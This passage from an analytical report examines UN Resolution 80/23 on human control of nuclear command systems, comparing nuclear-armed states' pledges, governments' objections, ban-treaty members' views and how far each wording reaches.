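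The Observer Research Foundation suggests that the votes also reflect how states close to a nuclear power see the danger. Bangladesh, Kazakhstan, Nepal and Vietnam fit this explanation, since each borders at least one nuclear-armed state and voted yes. But Finland and Poland border Russia, Mongolia lies between Russia and China, and South Korea borders North Korea, and all four abstained. A government may be more worried because it is near a nuclear power, but still be unwilling to vote against the wishes of an ally or a powerful neighbour.

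Belgium, Canada and Japan abstained on the text as a whole but voted to put the subject on the 2026 agenda. They evidently wanted the debate to continue without endorsing this version of the rule. South Korea, however, joined the opponents in voting against the paragraph on technical faults, which received 94 votes, the fewest of the three.

Two other resolutions passed on 1 December. A general one on military AI passed by 167 votes to 5, so including nuclear command lost the sponsors about 50 supporters. The yearly resolution in favour of the TPNW passed by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. Resolution 80/23 had almost the same number of supporters, but only a fifth as many opponents and far more abstentions. Many governments that reject a ban on nuclear weapons were apparently unwilling to vote against keeping them under human control.

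### From the Assembly to the treaty

The resolution is not binding, so its supporters have to hope that it changes what governments expect of one another. Mennesson and Harjani think it has begun to do so. In their view, it gives later talks a common reference point and a regular place to discuss a subject that nuclear-armed states have kept to themselves. They also take the opposition as a sign that the resolution matters, because governments would have little reason to resist a text without influence. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since governments also vote against resolutions merely to record their disagreement.

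The resolution is unlikely to create customary law soon. A rule becomes custom when states follow it consistently because they believe the law requires them to. The International Court of Justice said in 1969 that a treaty rule can become custom quickly only if the states whose interests are specially affected also follow it. Only the nuclear-armed states have launch systems to regulate, and they can say that they keep people in control as a policy, not because the law requires it. Supporters could reply that countries exposed to fallout are specially affected too. Even then, supporters would need some of the nuclear powers to accept the rule as law, and none of those powers voted for even a non-binding demand.

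The supporters' numbers give them more bargaining power inside the NPT, because consensus there requires their agreement too. Two groups are especially important. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) helped to win the 13 disarmament steps of 2000. All six members voted for Resolution 80/23, and three of them sponsored it. The Non-Aligned Movement has about 120 members, mostly developing countries. Most of them supported the resolution, but the three with nuclear weapons, India, North Korea and Pakistan, did not. Those three do not take part in Review Conferences, so the Movement can call for human control there without satisfying them.

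Their absence also means the NPT could not set one rule for every nuclear power. The TPNW gives its members a third forum in which to press for such a rule. In December 2026, all 75 members called for nuclear weapons to remain under human control (Periódico Zócalo, *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*, 2026), at a meeting the nuclear powers did not attend.

The Assembly's debate was due to resume in autumn 2026. An agenda item lets states discuss a subject, but they can vote on a new draft only if a sponsor submits one. It is unclear whether anyone did so at that session, or with what result.

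The sponsors of any successor to Resolution 80/23 would have to choose between a broader text and wider support. They could request doctrines from all nine nuclear-armed states and define human control, which would bring the text closer to a single rule but give the nuclear powers more to oppose. Or they could limit the demand to the decision to use nuclear weapons and acknowledge that AI might improve early warning. That might win over Belgium, Canada and Japan, and perhaps China, which has already accepted the narrower principle, but the text would no longer cover the software used to inform a president whether an attack is under way.

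## What the nuclear-armed states have pledged, and why they resist a demand

None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for Resolution 80/23, yet six of them have said publicly that people will decide whether to use their nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint pledge in 2022. China followed in 2024, India in 2025 and Russia in 2026. These six therefore disagreed with the resolution's supporters over how much of the launch process a promise should cover and whether other countries may hold them to it, not over whether machines should be allowed to launch missiles.

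### The promises of 2022 to 2024

The broadest pledge is in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*, a working paper dated 29 July 2022 that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to that year's NPT Review Conference. The three promised human control and involvement in every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This covers the warning and advice a leader receives before deciding, but the three governments decide for themselves which actions are critical, and they gave no examples. They might well count software that declares an attack as critical but not software that sorts satellite images.

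In the same paper, they said they would keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action". This is hard to reconcile with launch on warning, which may leave an American president less than ten minutes to decide. The two promises depend on each other, because a leader with no time to question a computer's assessment has little control over what informs the decision.

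The three nuclear-weapon States presented human control as one of several measures "that the Review Conference could endorse". They offered the NPT's parties this language almost four years before Guterres's call on the same subject, and in one respect it was broader than his. The 2022 conference ended without an agreed document, and the pledge remained a statement by the three governments.

Britain had made its own pledge a few weeks earlier, in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the defence ministry's June 2022 policy on military AI. The ministry promised to keep British nuclear weapons under human political control at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems.

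In the Nuclear Posture Review that followed in October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This is stricter than "involvement" because it requires a person's approval.

Congress put part of the idea into law in December 2024. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 contains a statement of policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". A president cannot repeal a law alone, so the statement should last longer than a posture review. But it is narrower, because it covers the weapons and the authentication and execution of orders but not the warning and advice that come before an order. It also carries no penalty. In 2023, members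 of both parties introduced a bill to bar federal spending on any autonomous system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it.

The United States also tried to persuade other governments to adopt its wording. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which contained the joint pledge of 2022 almost word for word. It removed the pledge before launching the final version with more than 40 other governments in November 2023. Most of those governments had no nuclear weapons and so nothing to promise, so the cut may have made them easier to recruit. It also allowed nuclear-armed states to join without saying anything about their own launch decisions.

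In September 2024, about 60 governments endorsed the Blueprint for Action at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), a series begun by the Netherlands and South Korea. The Blueprint repeated the 2022 wording and added that it did not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. China did not endorse it. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the declaration. France and the United Kingdom signed, but China and the United States did not.

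China made its pledge to the United States alone. On 16 November 2024, two months after China declined the Blueprint, President Xi Jinping met President Joe Biden in Lima. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", wording that the UN General Assembly later quoted in Resolution 80/23. They signed no agreement, and each government published its own account of the meeting. The pledge covers only the decision, so China could fully automate its early warning without breaking it. The United States had already promised more alongside its allies, but it did not obtain the same commitment from China.

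A change of president did not end the broader American pledge. On 31 October 2025, after the committee vote on the draft of Resolution 80/23, a French diplomat delivered France, the United Kingdom and the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), which reiterated the three Western nuclear powers' "long-standing commitment" in practically the same words as in 2022. The Trump administration renewed the promise on the day it voted against the draft. The Assembly credits only France and the United Kingdom with the promise, which understates what the United States has said.

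### India, Russia and the three that have made no pledge

Explaining India's abstention to the committee on 3 November 2025, its delegate said that "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Like the Chinese-American statement, this covers only the decision. It was one sentence in a long speech about several resolutions, and India did not describe how it puts the principle into practice. India could not make such a statement as an NPT party because it has not joined the treaty, and four days earlier it had told the same committee that there was "no question" of joining as a state without nuclear weapons.

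Russia made its statement in a national report to the 2026 NPT Review Conference. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an article in the newsletter Strategic Simplicity, quotes the passage. Russia first said that, under its published doctrine, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. It then said that it "ensures decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons", including strict control by the highest military and political leaders, and that this was "an absolute constant" as technology advanced. The article describes the Russian statement as the first of its kind known to its writer, and welcomes it partly because Brazil, the New Agenda Coalition and the Non-Aligned Movement had all asked for such language in their own papers.

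The Russian wording is hard to compare with the others. No state has chosen a broader subject than "the field of nuclear weapons", which could cover warning and planning as well as launch. But involvement and judgment may amount to less than control. The word "decisive" strengthens the wording, since it would exclude an officer who merely presses a button when prompted by a screen. It is less clear whether the wording would exclude Perimeter, a Soviet-era system designed to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Leaders would have to activate Perimeter in advance, and Russia could argue that their judgment was decisive at that point. The passage also describes what Russia does now, and only the phrase about a constant suggests a promise about the future.

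Pakistan has called for a rule that would apply to all states, but has not said what its own practice is. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, its defence minister, Khawaja Asif, told the Security Council in September 2025 that AI applications "without meaningful human control, should be prohibited". He listed AI-driven command and control systems among the grave dangers. A prohibition would go further than any of the pledges, and further than Resolution 80/23, on which Pakistan abstained a few weeks later. But Asif was speaking about military AI in general, and calling for a ban does not commit a government to anything until others agree to it.

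Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution, and neither is listed among the states that explained their votes on it in Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), a disarmament group's record of the committee's work. Israel did explain its votes on several other nuclear resolutions. It has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and a promise about who would decide to use them would come close to admitting that it does.

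North Korea's delegate told the committee outright that the country's right to nuclear weapons "should not be questioned or put on the table of discussion", according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He was rejecting other drafts, which called on North Korea to disarm, but his objection would apply equally to a draft on how it controls the weapons.

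North Korea has also published a law that could be read as allowing a nuclear launch without human control. The law, of September 2022, gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, but provides that if an enemy attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". This could mean that a machine would launch the missiles, or that officers have standing orders to fire if they lose contact with Kim. Other governments cannot tell which, and North Korea may prefer that uncertainty because the threat is meant to discourage an attack on Kim himself.

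### How far the wording reaches

Set side by side, the pledges differ most on whether they cover the information a leader receives before deciding.

| Date | States | Form | Words on human control | Covers warning and advice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Working paper for the NPT Review Conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, if critical |
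| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | A human "in the loop" for critical actions that inform or execute the president's decisions | Yes, if critical |
| 16 November 2024 | China, United States | Separate official accounts of a leaders' meeting | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| December 2024 | United States | Statement of policy in a defence act | "positive human actions" to execute the president's decisions | No |
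| 31 October 2025 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Joint explanation of vote | Repeats the 2022 pledge | Yes, if critical |
| 3 November 2025 | India | Explanation of vote | "decisions to use nuclear weapons would be taken by humans" | No |
| 2026 | Russia | National report to the NPT Review Conference | "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |

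Installing a program that told a leader of an incoming attack without any officer checking the data first would break the pledges of France, the United Kingdom and the United States, unless they claimed that announcing an attack was not critical, which nobody would believe. It would not break China's or India's pledge, as long as the leader gave the order. Only the first three states have clearly promised anything about the steps before the order, where AI is most likely to appear. The Assembly's demand added those steps for the other states.

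### What Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026

China and the United States returned to the subject in November 2026, when President Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. The public accounts of what they agreed do not match. Trump said both sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that this agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

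Bessent's version would be wider than the 2024 statement, since it covers every military decision, presumably including nuclear ones. It is also weaker, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation after a glance is involved in the decision but may not control it. The Chinese phrase is wider still and would apply to factory robots as well as missiles. None of the three phrases mentions nuclear weapons.

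The lack of a written text is a bigger problem than the wording. In 2024 each government published the same commitment in its own account, and the Assembly could quote it a year later. Neither government has put Bessent's version in writing, so neither has to explain itself if it later acts differently. The 2024 commitment therefore remains the clearest statement the two have made to each other about nuclear use.

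The United States and China may have a forum for clarifying the rest. After an earlier summit, in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). If that channel covers military systems, it could be more useful in a crisis than another general statement, because one side could ask the other whether an alarming signal was a software fault.

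### The complaint about AI's benefits

The only reason the three Western nuclear powers gave for voting against Resolution 80/23 was that it did not "sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. India, which abstained, made a similar point, saying that AI could have positive effects on nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology.

A serious argument for this resistance is that old warning systems have produced false alarms, and a more accurate program might prevent the next one. Officials who hear only about the dangers of AI may keep a worse system because nobody will blame them for keeping it. The resolution addresses the risk of accidental nuclear war, so it should mention that refusing a better tool can also cause an accident, but it does not.

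But several governments that voted in favour had the same complaint. Australia told the committee that the text would have benefited from "more balance" and a reference to AI's opportunities. Switzerland wanted more on how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and thought the paragraph on technical faults confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI. It abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution. Japan abstained on the whole text because of the balance between risks and opportunities, but it praised Mexico's efforts and offered to keep talking.

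The demand itself presupposes that some states will use AI in nuclear command. A government could install better warning software the next day and still comply, as long as people supervised it. The complaint is a fair comment on the preamble but a weak reason for voting no, and it probably was not the main reason for states that would have had to follow the rule.

### Secrecy and the breadth of the rule

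Russia came closer to identifying the difficulty when it called the subject "extremely sensitive". An enemy could learn to deceive a country's software if it knew how the software recognised an attack, and would know where to cause a delay if it knew which steps had to wait for a person. The danger is greater for countries with smaller arsenals, whose deterrent depends more on hiding where their weapons are and how orders would reach them.

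China made this argument to the committee on 30 October 2025, when it objected to a Japanese draft on disarmament. It said that transparency measures should be voluntary and should allow for differences in the size of states' forces, their nuclear policies and their security. Pakistan made a similar argument about Resolution 80/23. According to Mennesson and Harjani, it complained that the sponsors had overlooked how much states differ in how they run their command systems and what they disclose about them. Russia was the bluntest, arguing in its report to the 2026 Review Conference that an "ill-considered" transparency policy could increase strategic risks instead of reducing them.

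Supporters can answer that the Assembly asked only for a published doctrine, not for access to any of this. In their 2022 working paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already committed themselves to "transparency of nuclear policy, doctrine, and budgeting" and encouraged others to do the same. Australia argued that openness about doctrine helps build the trust that disarmament needs. Russia itself published a sentence about human judgment a few months after the vote, evidently without harming its security.

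Secrecy is therefore a strong argument against inspections but a weak one against this resolution. It still creates a problem for supporters, because a doctrine with all the details removed will do little to reassure a suspicious rival.

Opponents could make a better argument from the breadth of "command, control and communications", although Russia, India and the three Western powers did not use it in their explanations. The demand covers whole systems, including the equipment that encrypts and relays an American launch order in seconds, and nobody wants an officer to approve each relay. If control means approval at every step, the rule would slow down orders and might make the system less reliable. Every nuclear-armed state already complies if control means only that somebody is in charge of the system as a whole.

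The Western pledge avoids this by referring only to critical actions. A rule with the same limit would apply to the few steps where a machine's mistake could start a war, but its weakness is that each state decides which steps those are.

The resolution's supporters would reply that "oversight" already covers routine equipment, since people can oversee a relay without approving each message. They also have good reason not to limit the resolution to the decision alone, because a leader can freely make a decision based on a false alarm. Egypt wanted a still wider debate, citing risks across "the entire lifecycle of nuclear weapons". Switzerland was closer to the real fault when it said that the text did not address what is specific to human control in the nuclear field. The sponsors could have answered much of the objection by naming the functions that worried them most.

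### Who should discuss it, and when

Russia objected mainly to the forum. It told the committee that separating the nuclear uses of AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in striking first. It depends on missile defences, conventional weapons and warning times as well as software, so a country might reasonably refuse to limit its software unless a rival limited something else. Two governments negotiating in private can sometimes arrange such an exchange, but the General Assembly cannot.

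China's conduct in 2024 supports this view. In September it declined to endorse a text that about 60 other governments endorsed, but in November it accepted a shorter one with the United States. China may have found the shorter text easier to accept because it was narrower, but which governments were involved probably mattered too.

Mexico had tried to reassure the nuclear powers on this point, stressing when it introduced the draft that it was proposing no new mechanism or process. Australia voted yes but agreed that the nuclear-weapon States bear the ultimate responsibility and must be part of any future discussion, and it encouraged Mexico to keep engaging them. The resolution does not prevent the nine nuclear-armed states from talking among themselves.

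The nuclear powers are hardly holding the discussion that Russia said should come first. *Messages from Moscow* reports that Russia, in the same document in which it affirmed human judgment, ruled out taking up measures to reduce nuclear risks in the group of five nuclear-weapon States, the most obvious place for that discussion. The American delegation told the committee that China and Russia "have not engaged in meaningful arms control". In the United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025), it added that disarmament was not suffering from "a shortage of conferences, working groups, or joint statements". This remark was about disarmament in general, but it fits the American vote against putting the subject on the Assembly's next agenda. If other countries have to wait for the nuclear powers to finish their discussion, they will wait a long time.

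Russia also called the resolution "clearly premature". It said that governments have not agreed on what artificial intelligence is or what human control means, and that any commitment made before they do would be speculative and open to many interpretations. India likewise mentioned concepts "on which there is a lack of common understanding". The worry is legitimate, because two governments could accept the same sentence, build quite different systems and later accuse each other of cheating, which would leave them more suspicious than if they had promised nothing.

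Egypt drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty and called for an urgent discussion, based on scientific evidence, "before it is too late". The resolution asks states to work out common understandings, and they could hardly agree on definitions without first agreeing to discuss the subject. Zimbabwe (2025) objected to the word "possible" in the resolution's title, saying the risks were "not merely possible, they are real", but offered no evidence for this. Even so, governments are more likely to accept limits on systems before they have paid to build them.

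Russia's own conduct also weakens its case. Within months it gave the NPT's parties an assurance about "decisive human involvement and judgment", but the quoted passage does not define those words. A government can evidently make a useful statement before everyone has agreed on the terms. Russia may really have wanted to choose the words itself.

### Whether a pledge is enough

The Western powers restated their pledge immediately after explaining why they voted against the resolution, implying that they already do what it requires. On that view, the demand adds nothing to safety and only gives other countries grounds to ask questions that the nuclear powers do not want to answer. A national policy is also easier to correct if general wording turns out to have awkward consequences, such as forbidding an automatic safeguard against unauthorised launch.

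Concern about precedent probably played a part. In the same speech, France, the United Kingdom and the United States denied that the TPNW contributes "in any way" to customary international law. They did not say this about Resolution 80/23, a much weaker text. But governments wary of new customary rules have a reason to vote against a "demand" even when they agree with its content, because a recorded objection makes it harder for anyone to claim later that they accepted the rule. This would also explain why they voted against the draft instead of abstaining like China. Reaching Critical Will records that the four nuclear-weapon States that opposed the draft were also the four that requested votes on it.

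The supporters saw some value in the pledges. The Assembly took note of them and urged other states to make "similar explicit declarations", which Australia welcomed. But supporters also wanted the nuclear powers to have to answer to somebody. Zimbabwe said that these states owe the whole international community an account of their disarmament, through the NPT's Review Conferences. Iran welcomed the resolution as a step towards transparency and accountability, and said that some states put technological advantage ahead of collective security.

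The argument from existing policy works best for France and the United Kingdom, whose pledge covers most of what the Assembly demanded. It works almost as well for the United States, although the Chinese-American statement shows that Washington will also accept a weaker commitment. Russia could not have used the argument in October 2025, when it had apparently made no pledge, and Israel and North Korea still cannot. Those three states are the strongest reason for a rule that does not depend on each government's willingness to make a pledge.

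A demand that no one can enforce would not have made any of the nuclear-armed states comply, or reassured a rival that did not already believe their pledges. Its practical value lies in setting a single standard, covering warning systems too, against which others could compare what each of the nine says and does. Hoping to win over the nuclear powers, Mexico weakened the draft during consultations that began in July 2025. Egypt voted for the text but regretted that it had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon States had still "elected to turn their back".

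## The view that human control is not enough

The nuclear powers and the supporters of Resolution 80/23 disagree about how to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. Many members of the treaty that bans nuclear weapons (the TPNW) and the campaigners who work with them think the weapons are dangerous whether people or machines control them. People ordered the only two nuclear attacks in history, on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, and a rule requiring human control would have allowed both.

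### The risk that remains

A leader could order a nuclear strike deliberately, for example to avoid losing a war, or by mistake, after a false alarm. A machine could also launch missiles without an order. A rule that requires human control only over the decision to launch would prevent only the machine's launch. Extending the rule to warning software might make a mistaken order less likely, but it would not prevent a deliberate one.

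No government has clearly admitted to having a system that launches nuclear weapons without human action, so a promise of human control would mainly keep states from adding a new danger. The critics are right that most of today's risk would remain.

People who hold this view can point to recent nuclear threats, all made by humans. In June 2022, four months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the TPNW's members condemned all nuclear threats, "whether they be explicit or implicit and irrespective of the circumstances", as Wilkins reported for the news site Common Dreams. The inclusion of implicit threats matters because a state that relies on nuclear deterrence is always making one. In 2026 the German branch of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) criticised its government for saying nothing about nuclear threats by President Trump, according to IALANA (2026), an association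 of lawyers opposed to nuclear arms.

People have also come close to launching nuclear weapons by mistake. In some of those cases, an officer's doubts about an alarm helped prevent a launch, whereas an automatic system might have fired. Even someone who wants to abolish the weapons therefore has a good reason to keep people involved in launch decisions.

### The first Review Conference of the ban treaty

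The TPNW's members held their first Review Conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. The Associated Press (AP) reported that 75 countries have ratified the treaty, 26 have signed but not ratified it, and 46 are observers, a total of almost 150 of the UN's 193 members (*UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, Daily Sitka Sentinel, 2026). The total may be too high, because signatories that have not ratified the treaty formally attend as observers and AP may have counted some of them twice. ICAN's head, Melissa Parke, counts 101 countries by combining members and signatories, though only the 75 members have accepted the treaty's obligations (Parke, *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review*, 2026).

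All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, and Japan also stayed away. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the Hiroshima bombing at 13, criticised the Japanese government for not attending at a campaigners' forum the day before the conference opened, as Karim reported in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* (2026).

The members adopted a declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). In the declaration, they warned that AI and other new technologies in "nuclear command, control, communication and early warning systems" could increase nuclear risks, and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. They mentioned early warning explicitly, whereas Resolution 80/23 covers it only implicitly. In AP's paraphrase, they called for human control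 over the weapons themselves, which is broader than the control over their use that Guterres requested in April.

Human control was a small part of what the members wanted, and a government could keep a person in charge of every launch while still doing almost everything they condemned. They said it was "imperative" for states to immediately stop relying on nuclear weapons in their military doctrines. Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) quotes them as challenging "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies". The Japanese campaigner Akira Kawasaki writes that the members listed expanding arsenals and moves to deploy new types of weapon among the developments that alarmed them (Kawasaki, *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ*, 2026).

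Parke told reporters that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers despite their absence. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. But both steps concern past tests, and neither country gave up any weapons. In the Arms Control Association's less optimistic statement to the conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), Libby Flatoff said the TPNW had not put enough pressure on the nuclear-weapon States and was "not an adequate response" by itself.

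### Whether promises of control make the weapons respectable

Some campaigners think a promise of human control could do harm. Parke told the conference on its first day that there was "no such thing as the responsible management of a genocidal capability", allAfrica reports. Nuclear powers use the word "responsible" themselves, as France, the United Kingdom and the United States did when they made their 2022 pledge in a paper on "responsible practices" for nuclear powers.

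On this view, voters and other governments may feel safer once a nuclear power has promised to keep people in control of its weapons. They may then press it less to disarm, so it may keep the weapons longer. The total danger could grow even if every government kept its promise.

This would be especially damaging for the TPNW. The treaty does not bind the nuclear-armed states, so its members depend on making the weapons disreputable. At their 2022 meeting they committed to "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing nuclear weapons". A pledge that makes an arsenal look well managed works against that. Ray Acheson made a similar complaint in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) about some nuclear powers' interest in reporting more about their arsenals, finding it hard not to see this as "a disingenuous way to distract from their failure to disarm".

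There is little direct evidence that pledges on human control have this effect, and historical examples support both sides. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Public protest faded, and the two superpowers carried out more tests underground after the treaty than they had carried out in total before it. In 1925 governments banned the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to keep them. That limit did not prevent a full ban, though governments did not agree to one until 1993.

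The test ban is an imperfect parallel because it ended the fallout that people were protesting, whereas very few people have protested the software in nuclear command. A pledge on human control therefore has much less public pressure to relieve, at least for now.

The objection is also stronger against national pledges than against the General Assembly's demand in Resolution 80/23. A government that writes its own pledge chooses the words and takes the credit, but under the resolution other countries can ask it what it has done. Six nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution, which suggests that they didn't see it as an easy way to gain respectability.

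The resolution's caveat that reducing risk is no substitute for disarmament also answers part of the objection. The UN General Assembly reinforced it by repeating "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons" in three of the four operative paragraphs. No government could honestly cite that text as approval of its arsenal. But the sentence that China and the United States agreed on in 2024 lacks the caveat, and the public is more likely to hear about short promises of that kind.

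### Asking for control and abolition together

The TPNW's members want nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons and to keep them under human control until then. These demands are consistent, just as opponents of the death penalty can demand fair trials in capital cases without supporting executions.

TPNW members have to be careful when they call for human control. Article 1 of the treaty bans the use of nuclear weapons under any circumstances, so they cannot accept a launch even if a president orders it. They can only say that a launch by machine would be worse, or more likely to happen by accident. Article 1 also forbids them to assist anyone in possessing the weapons. Asking for human control hardly counts as assistance, but helping a nuclear power design a safer command system might.

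Article 4 of the TPNW lets a state join while it still has nuclear weapons if it takes them out of operation immediately and then destroys them under a legally binding plan (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). At their 2022 meeting, the members set a ten-year limit for destroying the weapons. So they have already accepted the idea of an interim measure, and theirs is much stronger than human control, because neither a machine nor a frightened leader can launch weapons within a few minutes when they are not ready to fire.

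Taking weapons out of operation would be a more natural interim demand for these states, but the nuclear powers are far less likely to agree to that than to human control. Most of them already say that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but none of them would leave its whole arsenal unable to fire.

Campaigners have asked for more than the conference apparently did. Reaching Critical Will wants the nuclear-armed states to keep AI out of nuclear command systems completely and to maintain "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons and their delivery systems". If governments accepted the ban on AI, the rule on human control would matter mainly for older automation. The group also wants those states to abolish the weapons immediately, and it advises other countries to say clearly that risk reduction does not replace disarmament.

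Mexico, which belongs to the TPNW and led the work on Resolution 80/23, is more moderate. At the campaigners' forum, its diplomat Braulio Fausto repeated the warning about shorter decision times but also acknowledged that AI might identify threats more accurately.

The two demands could still conflict in a negotiation. The nuclear powers might offer a sentence on human control, which would require them to change little, and refuse to promise any cuts in warheads. Countries that want disarmament would then have to choose between a small gain and no agreement. Reaching Critical Will advises rejecting any language that weakens existing disarmament commitments. Under that test, these countries could accept the sentence as an addition to those commitments but not as a replacement for them.

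### The decades before elimination

The best argument for a rule on human control is that the weapons will be around for a long time. Laura Boldrini, a member of the Italian parliament, told the forum that states were paying for weapons systems designed to operate until 2085, and in some cases beyond 2100. ICAN estimates that spending on nuclear arsenals reached $118.8 billion in 2025, 19% more than the year before.

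The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo, said the idea that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them, "whether by design or by accident, defies credibility". His country, South Africa, dismantled its own nuclear weapons.

Arithmetic supports both arguments. If the chance of a nuclear attack were 1% a year, the chance of at least one in the 74 years to 2100 would be about 52%. At 0.1% a year, it would be about 7%. Nobody knows the real yearly risk, and the absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 does not establish it, because 81 years without one are statistically compatible with a risk of more than 3% a year. Mabhongo is right that any constant risk makes an attack likely if it lasts long enough. A modest interim measure would still be worth having, because lowering the yearly risk from 1% to 0.8% would reduce the chance of an attack by 2100 from 52% to about 45%.

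The Arms Control Association wants both human control and disarmament. It urged the TPNW's members to unite around a "core nuclear weapons elimination agenda" that includes a freeze on the size of arsenals, new talks between the United States and Russia, and keeping a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use. It also wants the five nuclear-weapon States to begin technical talks on reducing the risks of AI and to report regularly on their progress.

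### The case for keeping the weapons

Supporters of nuclear deterrence disagree that abolition would make countries safer. They argue that the fear of nuclear retaliation has helped prevent a major war between the great powers since 1945. Without that fear, they say, a country with a strong conventional army might feel free to attack its neighbours, and a government that had secretly kept a few warheads could threaten everyone else.

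Germany, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on NATO's, told the 2026 NPT Review Conference that it had to concentrate on strengthening its deterrence and defence. According to IALANA, Germany added that NATO had never hindered nuclear disarmament and that its own commitment to the NPT was unshakeable. ICAN's German branch replied that the government was managing the status quo instead of changing it. Acheson recalls that Poland went further in 2023, saying that pursuing the NPT's goals must not reduce any state's security.

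Russia's invasion of Ukraine made this view more popular in northern Europe. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *TPNW2MSP*, Finland and Sweden, which were then moving to join NATO, voted against the General Assembly's annual resolution on the TPNW for the first time in 2022, and neither attended the treaty's next meeting. Both governments had long supported disarmament but had apparently decided that they needed nuclear protection more.

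The TPNW's members answered in their 2026 declaration that nuclear weapons threaten "the security of every state", including those that own them. Reaching Critical Will argues that deterrence itself depends on nuclear risk, because a threat works only if someone might carry it out. This is a sound objection to the claim that deterrence is free of risk. It does not show that the risk is greater than that of a large conventional war in a world without nuclear weapons, and no evidence can settle that comparison.

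Supporters of deterrence have their own reason to want human control. A nuclear threat works only if the enemy believes it will be safe as long as it does not attack, and a launch system that might react to a false alarm weakens that belief. Supporters can therefore accept a rule requiring human control without agreeing that nuclear weapons should be eliminated soon.

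## What has to stay under human control, and how it could be checked

Governments that disagree about whether to keep nuclear weapons can still agree that people should control them, but they have not agreed on what people must control. Guterres spoke of human control over the weapons' "use". China and the United States promised to keep human control over "the decision to use" them. The United States also joined France and the United Kingdom in promising human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision. Russia says human judgment is decisive "in the field of nuclear weapons", and the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight over entire nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems.

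All five formulas seem to rule out letting a computer start a nuclear war on its own. They differ over what a computer may do before a person gives the order, and some would be much harder than others for a foreign government to check.

### One launch under five formulas

Suppose an AI system merges satellite and radar data, rates a missile attack on the United States as likely, and ranks the president's strike options. The president reads the result, chooses an option and orders the launch. Officers can see that the system is running, but none examines its assessment or ranking before the president reads them.

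| What people must control | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Use" (Guterres) | Probably satisfied | A president ordered the launch and crews carried it out |
| "The decision to use" (China and the United States) | Satisfied | The president chose the response |
| "All actions critical to informing and executing" a decision (France and the United Kingdom) | Breached | Nobody controlled the assessment that informed the president |
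| "The field of nuclear weapons" (Russia) | Unclear | A person judged how to respond, but software judged whether there was an attack |
| NC3 systems as a whole (Resolution 80/23) | Unclear, probably breached | Officers watched the system but did not control what it told the president |

The United States would have kept its promise to China and broken the one it made with France and Britain.

Whether a system that advises the president satisfies Resolution 80/23 depends on what "control" means, which the Assembly left undefined. A government could say it controls the system because its staff tested it, set its limits and can switch it off. Critics would answer that switching it off is useless once the president has acted on its advice. The critics would have the better argument, because the Assembly asked for control as well as oversight.

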